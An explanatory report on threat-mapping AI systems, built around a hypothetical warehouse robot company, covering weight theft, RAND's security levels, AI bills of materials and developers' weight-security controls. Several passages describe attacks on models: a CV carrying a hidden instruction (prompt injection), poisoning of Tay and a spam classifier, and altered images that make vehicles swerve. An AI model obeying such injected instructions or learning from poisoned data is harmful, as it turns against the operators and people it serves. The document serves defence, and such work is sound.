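# Threat mapping for AI systems: model weights, training data and robots as targets

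## How AI systems differ from conventional software as targets

A threat map records what an attacker might want from a system, the possible attacks on each target, the evidence for each attack and the defences against it. Security teams have long drawn such maps for ordinary software. A map of an AI system needs additional entries for the model weights, a file of numbers that determines the system's behaviour, and for the training data that produced them. If the system is a robot, the map also needs to cover the motors that act on the model's output.

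### Weights, training and inference

Most AI systems are built around a machine learning model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a RAND study on how to protect weights, put the count at anywhere from tens of millions to trillions. Anyone who has the weights and the comparatively small program that runs them has the model.

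Training sets the weights. The developer feeds examples into the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats until the outputs are good enough to use. Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on a smaller scale, with examples from one particular job. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, although some operators feed incoming data back into later training.

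A hypothetical company runs picking robots in its warehouses. It licenses a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The supplier trained the model largely on material from the internet, and the company fine-tunes it on recordings from its own aisles. The model performs inference each time it receives a camera image and returns an arm movement.

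Security specialists sort harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that it is accurate and complete, with no unauthorised changes. Availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) applies these properties to models. Copying a model without the owner's consent breaks its confidentiality. Altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output, called evasion, breaks its integrity. Data poisoning, the planting or altering of training data, also breaks integrity, and it breaks availability if performance falls so low that the model is useless. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, maps eleven kinds of attack to the same properties.

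*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses "privacy" where most security people use "confidentiality". The term covers both theft of information about the model and leaks of its training data.

### Four differences

The developer of an AI model pays for data, computing time and skilled staff, and the result is a set of weights that a thief can copy like any other file. Thieves steal conventional software too, but an online shop's code is worth little without the shop's stock and customers, while a stolen model does nearly everything the original does. Nevo and Lahav told SecurityWeek that advanced intruders can copy the weights without altering the original, so the owner may never find out. They give the example of a criminal who steals a model that detects financial fraud and studies its weights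 to look for ways past it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that stealing a model is often a step towards other attacks, because some of the most powerful ones require knowledge of the weights. RAND's study grades protection against theft on five security levels.

Nobody can check a model by reading it line by line. In a conventional program for a warehouse gate, a reviewer can find the line that opens the gate for a given badge and notice a badge number that should not be there. The picking model has no line for stopping when a person is in the way. That behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and any behaviour an attacker has added is also encoded in the weights. Comparing the file with an earlier copy helps only if the earlier copy was sound. This opacity also makes it harder to investigate a flaw after it is discovered. Bieringer and colleagues note that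 a flaw may come from bad data, from weights that the developer reused, or from code that introduced it during training, and that proving which one was the cause may be impossible.

Outsiders can change how an AI system behaves by supplying data that it trains on. In conventional software, such as a well-built web form, an address that a customer types goes into a database and leaves the program unchanged. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations with users. Those users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Vassilev and colleagues give two more real cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal malware service so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems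 were exposed to outsiders because they kept learning from newly received data. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, and these three cases are few and mostly date from around 2016.

Outside data can also steer a model during inference. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The attack changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The warehouse company faces a similar risk if its robots read labels that other firms print.

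A flaw in a model is also hard to patch. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never treats the typed text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from the operator or a stranger, so David C thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely.

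Other flaws in models raise similar problems. Bieringer and colleagues observe that the same attack often works on many different models, and that there may be hundreds of methods for computing a harmful change to an input, so blocking one gives little protection. Filters and limits around a model help, but the flaw stays in the weights. Removing it usually requires retraining, which may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. For prompt injection, retraining makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate the vulnerability. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptographic methods. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

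### What a robot adds

When a chatbot makes an error, it produces wrong text, which a person often reads before anything happens. A robot's controller turns the model's output into movement, usually without anyone checking it first. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and others in which a model mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. How much an error matters depends on what the machine does. In an example from Bieringer and colleagues, a vision system that confuses red with green is a nuisance at a supermarket checkout but a danger in a car.

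This changes the relative importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The warehouse company loses money if a rival copies its model, but an arm may hit a worker if someone alters the model, so integrity comes first. Attacks on availability can also become dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which increase the energy and time a model needs to answer. Such an attack would delay a document-sorting service, but a late output from a machine moving among people could be as harmful as a wrong one.

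David C's advice on prompt injection was written for software, but it also fits robots well. He tells designers to assume that an attacker who can confuse the model can use every tool it controls, and to limit the damage with ordinary, predictable safeguards outside the model. For a warehouse robot, the tools are motors, and one such safeguard would be a speed limiter that works without the model.

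### Official statements of the difference

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code of thirteen principles. The government justifies having a separate code for AI by citing differences from software, namely data poisoning, model obfuscation (which the code does not define), indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. Officials wrote the code as the basis for an international standard, and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a first version in April 2025. The current version, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), became a full European Standard that December, with a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national bodies to adopt it. Its introduction repeats the British reasoning almost word for word, citing "distinct differences compared to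 traditional software". The UK government has promised to update its text to match ETSI's, but in May 2026 its page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed no revision.

Several provisions of the ETSI standard follow from the four differences. Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it, because the discovery of poisoned data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)". They should also record the date and time they obtained it. They should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. They must have contingency plans for when they cannot supply an update. ETSI also warns, unusually for a security standard, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls.

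In a NIST report whose March 2025 edition is still current, Vassilev and colleagues write that machine learning systems are statistical and depend on data, which opens routes of attack beyond those that threaten traditional software. They add that many AI systems are also open to ordinary cyberattacks, which they leave to existing taxonomies. The British government and ETSI link the two fields more closely, classing AI security as a subset of cybersecurity.

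### Whether AI security is a separate subject

These documents establish that new attacks are possible but give no figures on how often they are used, and on that question the sceptics have a good case. An AI system runs on servers and in cloud accounts, behind passwords, and attackers prefer cheap, reliable methods. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper with input from 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that attackers overwhelmingly choose phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise over sophisticated attacks tuned to a model, which nobody has yet used on a large scale. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, so their account may understate what attackers do now. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse et al. assembled 32 incidents and traced many to a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. Bieringer and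 colleagues, who want separate reporting for AI incidents, concede that ordinary incidents are still more common.

Newer figures support this. In a yearly study sponsored by IBM (2026), the Ponemon Institute examined 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each, so together they account for at most 54% of the cases. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure is less striking given that only 40% of organisations in the study reported using any access controls on AI models and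 data.

Developers also report a mix of conventional and AI-specific problems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorts the security problems they report in AI projects into four themes: code, dependencies (the outside software a project relies on), models and data. Code and dependency problems resemble those of any software project, while model and data problems are specific to AI. The most frequent sub-theme was incompatibility between files, frameworks or dependencies, which also occurs in conventional software.

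The AI-specific part of a threat map should not wait. Counts of known incidents are likely to understate weight theft and data poisoning, because both are easy to miss. The counts also mostly cover how attackers got in, while defenders also need to know what damage can follow. Suppose that someone uses a familiar trick to get a password from an engineer at the warehouse company, then copies the fine-tuned weights and slips doctored recordings into the next round of fine-tuning. The company can change the password the same afternoon, but that does not bring back the copy or undo the effect of the recordings on the model. To repair the model, the company must return to weights from before the intrusion, if it can tell which those are, or find the bad recordings and train again.

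The costs in IBM's study fit this pattern of attackers getting in by familiar routes and doing new kinds of damage. The most expensive incidents on AI systems were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and prompt injection. They cost an average of $6.07 million and $5.89 million respectively, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

A threat map would also be misleading if it recorded only the damage and not the method of attack. Bieringer and colleagues describe practitioners who see a leaked model as a single problem, whether the thief copied the file or sent the model enough queries to train an imitation. Access control on the file stops the copying but doesn't stop a paying customer from sending queries, so the map needs a separate entry for each attack.

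Standards bodies have mostly built on ordinary security. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call traditional cybersecurity models essential but incomplete, and say this is why ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, exists. NIST is extending its general catalogue of security controls to training data, model weights and other AI components, in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Where its draft outline (NIST, 2026) lists an enhancement without the basic control, NIST assumes that the organisation already has that control in its underlying IT system. For the warehouse company, passwords, patches and cloud settings therefore come first, and the entries for weights and training data depend on them.

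## Listing what must be protected and who can reach it

Before a company assesses any attack, it needs a diagram of how data moves through the system and a list of every target. The list needs to show where each copy is stored and who can read or change it, because the company can't restrict access to a copy of its model that it has forgotten about.

### The example company

The warehouse company and its figures are invented. The company downloads an open vision-language-action model, whose weights anyone may copy from a public repository. The model has 7 billion weights (also called parameters) of 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, so the file is 14 GB. The company pays remote operators to steer the robots' arms while cameras and joint sensors record the movements. It fine-tunes the model on 50,000 of these demonstrations, using a rented cloud machine. A cloud server then sends the new weights to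 200 robots, and each robot runs the model on its onboard computer.

The downloaded weights are public, so the company doesn't need to keep them secret, but it does need to know that nobody has altered them. The demonstrations and the fine-tuned weights need protection from both theft and alteration.

### Drawing the data flow

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends a data-flow diagram as the minimum for a security review. The usual symbols are a rectangle for each person or outside organisation, a circle for each program and a pair of parallel lines for each data store. Arrows show how data moves between them, and Microsoft advises labelling each one with the type of data and the transfer protocol. One of the warehouse company's arrows might be labelled "fine-tuned weights, HTTPS".

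The next step is to mark the trust boundaries, which are lines around the parts of a system that deserve the same level of trust, usually because the same people control them. Where an arrow crosses a boundary, data may be passing from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and someone on the more trusted side has to decide what to check.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) diagrams two boundaries in a system where a robot receives commands through a cloud language model. One surrounds an edge server, a nearby computer that handles the operator's commands, builds the prompts and processes sensor data. The other surrounds the robot's own sensors, computer and controller, and is especially critical because it separates computing from physical movement. The operator, the cloud model, an external camera and the physical surroundings lie outside both boundaries.

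The warehouse company runs its model on the robots, so its robot boundary also encloses a copy of the weights. It needs another boundary around the update server, and one around the training machine and the stored demonstrations. These are the main flows that cross a boundary:

1. The training machine downloads the base model from the public repository.
2. Remote operators send demonstrations to the data store.
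3. Engineers copy the fine-tuned weights from the training machine to the update server.
4. The update server sends weights and software to the 200 robots.
5. The robots' cameras take in the warehouse floor, including labels that other firms have printed.
6. The robots send logs and recordings to the cloud, where engineers choose some of them for the next round of fine-tuning.

The logs feed back into training, so an image of something a stranger left in an aisle can pass from a camera into the logs, and from there into the training data. A diagram that shows only the running robots would miss this route into the weights. Shostack + Friends, a threat-modelling consultancy, draws diagrams of where training data comes from and keeps one side of them identical, so that differences in how each system learns stand out. The warehouse company could use the same method to compare automatic retraining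 on all its logs with retraining on recordings that an engineer has approved.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* includes training data stores, and the machines that host them, in the map. It also tells designers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider. This is harsh on the remote operators, most of whom will be honest, but it makes the company consider how it would notice bad recordings and recover from them.

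Microsoft also advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. If a technician sometimes carries weights to a robot on a USB stick because the wireless signal is poor, the diagram needs an arrow for that transfer.

### The inventory

Each store and machine in the diagram gets one or more rows in the inventory. The columns for who can read it and who can change it should list everyone with the technical ability, even if company policy forbids it.

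| Target | Where copies lie | Who can read it | Who can change it | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public repository, training machine, engineers' download folders | Anyone | Publisher, repository staff, engineers | Hidden harmful behaviour enters every later version |
| Demonstrations | Operators' stations, data store, labelling firm | Remote operators, data team, labelling firm | The same people | Robots learn a dangerous movement |
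| Checkpoints | Training machine, engineers' workstations | Engineers, cloud administrators | The same people | Training resumes from an altered file, or a thief gets a nearly finished model |
| Released weights | Update server | Engineers, cloud administrators | Release engineers, cloud administrators | All 200 robots run a harmful model |
| Weights on the robots | 200 onboard drives | Technicians, robot maker's support staff, anyone who removes a drive | Technicians, support staff, update server's administrators | A robot injures a worker, or a thief gets the finished model |
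| Evaluation set | Test server, engineers' laptops | Engineers | Engineers | A dangerous model passes its tests |
| Logs | Robots, cloud storage, monitoring supplier | Operations staff, monitoring supplier | Operations staff, anyone who controls a robot | Evidence of an attack disappears, or altered recordings enter training |
| Backups | Second cloud region, offline drives | Backup administrators | Backup administrators | No sound version remains to restore |
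| Control software and speed limits | Code repository, each robot | Engineers, technicians | Engineers, technicians, software suppliers | Arms move too fast near people |
| Passwords and keys for updates | Update server, engineers' accounts | Release engineers | Cloud administrators | An attacker sends any file to the whole fleet |

The 200 robots hold most of the copies of the weights. Each robot stores the full set so that it can keep working when the network fails, which makes 200 copies, or 2.8 TB in all. If each robot also keeps the previous version in case an update goes wrong, there are 400 copies.

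A thief needs only one of these copies, and the easiest to steal may be in a robot waiting for repair. Altering the weights on one robot affects only that robot, but altering them on the update server affects all 200. The company should therefore judge the secrecy of its weights by the worst-protected copy, and their integrity first by the copy the others are made from.

People often forget checkpoints, the snapshots of the weights that a training program saves so it can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model, and it may sit for months on a machine with looser access rules than the update server. Backups pose a similar risk because they remain after someone deletes the original. They are also the company's only way to restore weights from before an intrusion, so an attacker who can change the backups can prevent recovery.

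An evaluation set is the collection of test tasks engineers use to decide whether a new model is fit to release. Someone who can read it can see which situations the tests don't cover, and if they can also edit it, they can remove a test that a bad model would fail. The set is easy to leave off a list of assets to protect because it contains no weights and isn't used for training.

Suppliers' copies are the hardest to count. The labelling firm may hold all 50,000 demonstrations, and the robot maker's support staff may have copied a drive to diagnose a fault. The company can't see those machines, so it has to ask in the contract what each supplier keeps, how long they keep it and who has access.

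### Bills of materials for AI

A spreadsheet inventory goes out of date quickly and is hard for other programs to use. Software companies can partly solve this with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies can search their SBOMs to see whether they use that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

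Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. A working group added 36 fields for AI models and datasets to SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group considered 103 candidate fields and cut most of them because practitioners objected that few organisations keep such detailed records. The remaining fields include a model's type, training and limitations, and a dataset's source, size and preparation. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX, defined in Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), also covers machine learning models.

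A sample file in CycloneDX's *ai models and model cards* describes version 2.0 of a fictional text-to-speech model. It names the base model the system derives from, version 0.9.0, and links to a separate entry for the training data. The warehouse company could record its own model the same way. But the sample gives the dataset's version only as "SNAPSHOT", with a web address and no hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes with almost any edit to the file. Without a hash, someone could replace the data at that address and the bill of materials would look the same.

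The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) includes a dataset's hash, origin, collection method and processing steps in its voluntary list of minimum elements for AI. The list includes the model's version but not the dataset's. A hash identifies one exact state of the data, but two hashes don't show which state is newer. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) ask for a version or date as well. They warn that hashing is difficult for very large datasets and for collections of documents in a shared folder.

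The company can detect changes to its 50,000 recordings by hashing each one, listing the hashes, and then hashing the list. With a common 32-byte hash, the hashes take up only 1.6 MB. The hash of the list identifies the whole dataset, so recalculating it gives a different result if anyone has added, removed or edited a recording. The company must keep the original list where an intruder can't rewrite it. Signed models apply a related idea to weights.

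The G7 list has no element for where each copy is kept or who can open it, so it can't replace the inventory table. The working group also considered recording how much an AI system decides for itself, which it thought could help in judging the damage from a compromise. It left this out, which is a serious omission for a robot operator. Practitioners interviewed by Rajbahadur and colleagues also wanted records of configuration and deployment, which the SPDX working group postponed until version 3.1. The first release candidate of that version, announced in January (SPDX, 2026), adds hardware, services and operations. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists deployment settings among the details the new version can record for cloud services.

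General guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) doesn't fill these gaps. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from thirteen other countries, applies to AI software but adds no elements specific to it. It allows producers to leave out files that are not code, which seems to include weights and datasets.

Even the fields that an AI bill of materials does include are often empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a large public model repository. Their tool scored each bill for completeness out of 100. The mean was 54.31 and the highest score was 68.7. These scores are generous because 20 points were for basic fields that every bill contained.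 Only 39.35% of the bills named any datasets. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful one.

Some of the gaps may come from the tool, which recorded no training information for any model. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. Still, the warehouse company can't count on an automatically generated bill to name its base model's training data. The bill is more likely to do so if the model's page links to a research paper, since 65% of the bills with such a link named datasets, compared with 35% of the others.

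### How an inventory fails

The clearest sign that the inventory has failed is that nobody can say which version of the dataset trained the model in use. To test this, an engineer can pick a robot, compute the hash of its weights file and look for that hash in the release records. The matching record should identify the training run, and the run's records should identify the base model and the list of demonstrations. The inventory fails the test if any of these steps relies on someone's memory.

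Incomplete records make an incident harder to contain. Suppose the company learns that an intruder used a remote operator's account for two weeks in March. If its records are complete, it can find and withdraw every model trained on recordings from that account. Otherwise, it has to distrust every model trained since March, including the backups.

Other signs are easier to spot. The update server may have sent weights to 207 machines when the company owns 200 robots. The extra seven could be test rigs, or old robots that the company sold with the weights still on them. Two robots may report the same model version but hold weights with different hashes. A labelling firm may still have a working account a year after its contract ended.

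Documentation is often incomplete because teams lack time. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners in 2022 and 2023, and the main complaint was that tracing AI systems was ad hoc and inadequate. A machine learning engineer at a logistics software start-up said the firm usually put off documentation, which usually ended in "a lot of pain". The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks and targeted emails, but the sparse bills on Hugging Face also suggest that documentation is inadequate. Having the training program write the record at the start of each run helps. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every software version, which for the warehouse company should mean a new AI bill after every round of fine-tuning.

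Some cells will stay empty however careful the company is. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and they want the producer of an AI system to record such gaps as "known unknowns". CISA likewise advises SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. The warehouse company is the producer of its own fine-tuned system, so for the base model's training data it might write "publisher names the datasets, versions unknown, asked on 3 June, no reply". Whoever later judges the risk of poisoning will know that nobody has checked that data.

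## Judging how well weights are protected against theft

Once a company knows where its weights are, it has to judge who could steal them. A control that stops an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence agency, so the company has to specify which kind of attacker it means. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and four colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation.

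### RAND's attackers and levels

The study covers the theft, copying and imitation of the weights of frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. It leaves out tampering, which needs a separate judgement. Weights attract thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training a model and leaves only the cost of running it. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, a model from the US developer OpenAI, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words.

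The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from government national security. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for one operation. They also described five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | What the level adds |
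|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions such as software updates and strong logins |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good industry practice throughout, with managed devices, encrypted storage and monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Weights on a few closely watched servers, interfaces that resist copying, a programme against insider threats |
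| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Far fewer people and connections, strict limits on outgoing data, hardware protection during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks and special hardware that runs the model without releasing its weights |

The researchers also compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach and copy weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found a real attack that used it on any digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. Most of the evidence therefore concerns theft of other kinds of data. The table gives one vector from each category and shows where the warehouse company might be exposed to it.

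| Category | Example | Exposed point at the warehouse company |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | An attacker uses an unpatched flaw to run a program on a server | Training machine |
| Stealing credentials | An employee types a password into a fake login page | Engineers' cloud accounts |
| Undermining access control | An attacker exploits a flaw in the software that decides who may open a file | Cloud permission system |
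| Bypassing the main defences | An attacker finds a less protected copy | Old checkpoint on a workstation |
| AI-specific attacks | An attacker exploits a flaw in the software that loads or runs models | Update server and robots |
| Unusual access to data or networks | An attacker taps a communication line | Wireless link to the robots |
| Physical access | A thief takes a machine or its drive | Robot waiting for repair |
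| Supply chain | An attacker breaks into a supplier that has access | Robot maker's support staff |
| Human intelligence | Someone bribes or threatens an employee | Technicians and release engineers |

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. The final scores are rounded averages. Because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, some scores are based on few opinions.

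The scores also date from 2024, and AI has since made small teams more capable. In September 2026, three people from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was a test and not a theft. RAND's classes measure attackers by headcount and budget, so three people with a strong model may now belong in a higher class than their number suggests. A defender who relies on the 2024 scores should assume that each class can do somewhat more than the experts thought.

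A company's level depends on its worst-protected copy of the weights, because the theft of any one copy ends their secrecy. Suppose the warehouse company guards its update server well enough for level 3 but leaves the robots' drives unencrypted. Anyone with a screwdriver and ten minutes alone with a robot can take the weights, so the company has not reached even level 1.

Some of RAND's reasoning also doesn't apply to a company this small. The study assumes that customers use a frontier model online and that the model takes up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The warehouse model is a 14 GB file that fits on a USB stick, and 200 machines on a warehouse floor hold copies of it. RAND also sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. The company's base model is public, so a thief would gain only what fine-tuning added. For most rivals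 that would not justify a million-dollar operation, so level 2 is a sensible target for secrecy. Integrity still matters most for a robot, so protection against alteration should be stronger.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A rival who can't copy the weights may still learn how the developer made them. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It cites a finding that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms become nearly three times as efficient each year, so stolen techniques could save a competitor years of work.

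Researchers have identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. The weights can stay on a few servers, but a technique also exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. If the warehouse company discovered that one mix of demonstrations let it train with half as many recordings, an engineer could reveal that in one sentence over lunch, and no limit on network traffic would prevent it.

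The experts in this study rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Information can also leak without an attacker, such as when an employee says too much in a conference talk. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method and few machines hold it. At level 3 the developer adds formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme and checks on suppliers. At levels 4 and 5 the measures include government-standard vetting, shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

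An organisation can choose different levels for the two assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. However, protecting an insight requires suitable protection for the models that embody it, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Protection of weights is now a common promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a US group that evaluates AI models, finds it in the policies of 11 developers. Anthropic has published more detail than most about how it tries to keep the promise. Its standard for its more capable models, called ASL-3, aims to protect weights against most attackers. (The number 3 comes from Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond to RAND's level 3.)

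Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten controls in an appendix on weight security, four of which deal with stolen logins. Employees sign in with hardware security keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems that hold weights. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

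Two more controls limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Employees' devices run only software on an approved list, which blocks much malware however it arrives. Anthropic also divides its network into segments, so an attacker who takes over a less sensitive system can't easily move to the one with the weights.

The most important control on employee access is two-party approval, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the permission expires after a limited time. One bribed engineer or one stolen account is then less likely to be enough to steal the weights.

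The last three controls concern the theft itself. Limits on outgoing traffic slow the copying of very large files, and a later calculation of transfer times shows how much this helps a defender. Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. Central monitoring collects logs from across the company and flags unusual patterns.

These controls are sensible, and the warehouse company could adopt several of them cheaply. Hardware keys, hourly logins and a second approval for access to the update server would suit a firm of any size. Limits on outgoing traffic would help the company much less because its weights file is small.

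Outsiders can't easily tell how well the controls work. Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026 with the same ten controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, notes that the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means readers can confirm only that a control exists, not that it covers every system.

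Anthropic is more open about the attackers it does not claim to stop. It designed ASL-3 to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" and state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws. The term "sophisticated insiders" is misleading because Anthropic's definition does not depend on skill. It covers anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. The excluded employees are therefore the ones best placed to steal the weights, though two-party approval and monitoring still make theft harder for them.

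Another dispute is whether weights must be protected from the companies that host them. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at these companies. Anthropic requires its partners to apply equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protections against insiders and audit logs. These controls help against a dishonest employee of a partner, but they would do little if the partner itself decided to look at the weights, since it owns the machines.

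### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A developer at level 3 can keep out criminals but can't count on stopping a capable state.

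*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, because an outsider can't see whether a control has exceptions and could miss protections that the company keeps secret. The newspaper's account of the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

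But Anthropic's own statements lead to much the same conclusion, so this matters less than it seems. In its August report, the company says that its security does not cover advanced state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer has reached that standard. Because it excludes those state attackers, it does not claim level 4. Excluding employees with access to weights also makes it hard to claim all of level 3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. The article *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. For OpenAI, the public case depends more on the reported assessments.

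### What thieves have taken so far

The clearest losses of weights came from people who already had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its language model, and about a week later a copy was on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND treats at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best. Neither leak required a clever attack, because both developers had already given the weights to outsiders and couldn't get them back.

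Other thefts have involved information about how companies build AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of its technology. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. These cases fit RAND's warning about ideas, since a chat log or a folder of design documents is tiny compared with a frontier model.

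Attackers can also target suppliers. Hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and put it up for auction. CAIS, a US non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes the theft as part of a wave of attacks on the software that AI companies depend on, and says the data may be worth billions. Mercor also holds biometric records for verifying its experts' identities. For the warehouse company, the equivalent would be a break-in at the labelling firm, which has all 50,000 demonstrations. With those and the public base model, a competitor could repeat the fine-tuning without stealing the company's weights.

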